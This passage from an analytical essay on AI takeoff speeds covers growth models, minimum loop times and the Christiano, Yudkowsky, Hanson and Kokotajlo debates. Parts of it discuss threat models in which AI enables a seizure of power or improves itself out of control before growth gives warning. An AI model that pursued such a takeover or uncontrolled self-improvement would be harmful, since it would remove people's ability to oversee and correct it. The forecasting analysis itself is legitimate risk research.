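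Growth that reaches infinity in a finite time can still be slow for decades, though. In that last example, capability takes about 100 years to become infinite and rises by only about 69 units in the first fifty. If a loop always took a year and doubled capability each time, capability would multiply by about a million billion in fifty years but never become infinite. We therefore learn more from the theorem about how growth must eventually end than about how fast it will be before then.

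A doubling time can't replace the loop time in this result, because the doubling time also depends on how much each trip around the loop achieves. Suppose every trip takes a year, and capability grows 2-fold in the first year, 4-fold in the second, 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth. The doubling time falls from twelve months to six, then three, then one and a half. A loop that always takes a year can't produce infinite growth within a few years, though someone who watched only the doubling time might expect it to.

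Forethought thinks loop times probably have a minimum. Some loops take seconds, such as rewriting the software that surrounds an AI model, but these improve only a small part of the system and soon stop producing gains. Developing better ways to train models takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

Suppose each trip around the loop raises capability by 10% and takes 10% less time than the one before, and the first trip takes a year. If trips can keep getting shorter without limit, their times add up to ten years, at which point capability becomes infinite. If no trip can take less than a month, growth is almost the same for the first nine years, during which capability doubles about 3.3 times. Growth then settles at a steady rate, with capability doubling about every seven months, compared with every seven years at the initial pace.

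This path has the same shape as a switch between growth modes. Forethought expects growth to slow later, as capability approaches some upper limit.

The feedback loop behind past economic growth also had a minimum time to complete. In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, but each extra child needs about twenty years to grow up and start inventing. World product began to double in less than a generation around the middle of the twentieth century, shortly before growth stopped speeding up. That may be a coincidence, since falling birth rates could explain the end of the acceleration, and growth can keep speeding up despite a minimum loop time if each pass through the loop adds more than the last.

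A minimum loop time wouldn't make AI progress slow enough to be safe. Forethought notes that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers, even if progress otherwise followed the same curve.

### Could the danger come before the growth?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that world product is a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. He is most concerned about a point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may depend on different AI abilities and follow them after different delays, so either could come years before the other.

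An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace most workers, but it could be worth the money to a political faction. Speeding up the world economy also requires designing and testing products and building factories, so a seizure of power might be quicker. Kokotajlo notes that Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. World product was then taking 568 years to double, so the conquest lasted about 0.004 of a doubling.

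His main historical precedent is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but world growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. Even if the industrial transition window starts in 1700, most of these conquests came before it.

A commenter replied that growth in Europe was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought.

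Kokotajlo also thinks Christiano's test can mislead in both directions. If businesses take years to adopt new AI, growth could jump from 3% to 300% a year after a long period of obvious progress and public alarm. Or a very expensive AI could reach the point of no return with little warning, while its high cost kept growth gradual enough to pass the test.

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that economic growth should give some warning of AI's other large effects. He expects that an AI slightly worse than the most powerful one would bring almost as much growth and almost as much military power. If someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could probably have profited six months earlier by spending half as much on one that would only transform it.

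Yudkowsky replied in the dialogue that a technology can be nearly complete and still have almost no effect. For example, the reaction in a nuclear reactor dies out if each fission triggers slightly fewer than one further fission on average, and grows if it triggers slightly more. Christiano answered that if an AI could improve itself out of control in a day, an earlier AI could have done so in a month, so the earlier AI would have taken off first.

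The history of technology partly supports Christiano's view. Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* that broadly useful technologies such as electricity and the computer affect military strength slowly, partly by raising productivity across the economy. If AI follows that pattern, output is a reasonable indicator of military power. Nuclear weapons are a clear exception because they transformed war without first transforming the economy.

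Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes a tracker that uses direct measures of AI's economic impact instead of earlier but more speculative signs. This is a sensible way to find out whether growth has changed, but it is less useful to someone who needs to act before the change, especially if Kokotajlo is right about the order of events.

### Is output against time the wrong graph?

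Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization and the Singularity*, objects to plotting output against time at all. He would plot "optimization power", roughly the ability to find rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones, against the improved designs it produces. He argues that humans invented writing and science with much the same brains, so their underlying ability to design things has stayed roughly constant. But an AI that redesigned itself would change that ability too.

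A small model shows why this matters. Let K be the stock of useful knowledge and c the ability of whoever is adding to it:

dK/dt = cK

If c is fixed, K grows exponentially. If better knowledge also makes the designer more able, so that c is proportional to K, then K grows at a rate proportional to K², which gives a hyperbola with a B of 1. Design effort and results are related in the same way in both cases, but the graphs of K against time look very different. A minimum loop time would still keep K from becoming infinite.

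Yudkowsky therefore thought it made no sense to forecast a one-month doubling time regardless of which innovation came next. If the innovation were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe in a doubling time of about seven years. If it were an AI that improved itself and thought millions of times faster than people, he saw no reason why doubling should take as long as a month.

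*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange that followed. Hanson replied that his account concerned "realized capability", meaning population and the use of resources, and did not depend on which innovations produced it.

Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's view against history. If changes to the designer matter most, growth should have risen far more when human culture arose than with farming or industry, but Hanson found increases of similar size. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, yet few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers. He added that an AI able to rewrite itself might not know how to do so usefully.

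Yudkowsky answered that production comes at the end of a long chain of causes and may not reflect real improvements. For example, a new kind of wolf that is 20% better at hunting but needs 10% more energy may replace the old kind, even though the land will then support fewer wolves. He wanted to measure how quickly better designs replace worse ones, but admitted that biologists had long struggled to define this kind of progress. He later recast the question in *New report* as one about the returns an AI gets from investing its abilities in improving itself.

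Hanson has the better measure, since estimates of output go back thousands of years and nobody has a comparable record of optimization power. But Yudkowsky's objection doesn't depend on such a record. Anyone who extends the historical graph to AI has to assume that growth will still depend on capability in much the same way once AI is improving the designers.

### Choosing a unit

| Question | What to measure |
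|---|---|
| How wrong would a projection of the old growth rate be? | Old-mode count |
| How much does the economy grow before it settles at a new rate? | Output count |
| Can workers retrain, or a law pass, in time? | Years |
| How far can AI speed up its own improvement? | Loop time |
| Has AI passed a point of no return? | AI's abilities and who controls it, as well as output |

To judge whether people would have useful warning of a transition, we need to know both how many times output would double and how many years that would take. If world product doubled four times during a three-year transition, each doubling would take nine months on average. A legislature that needed three years to pass a law could not respond to the first doubling before the fourth was over. The four doublings between 1700 and 1950 took more than sixty years each on average, long enough for two generations to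 see what had changed.
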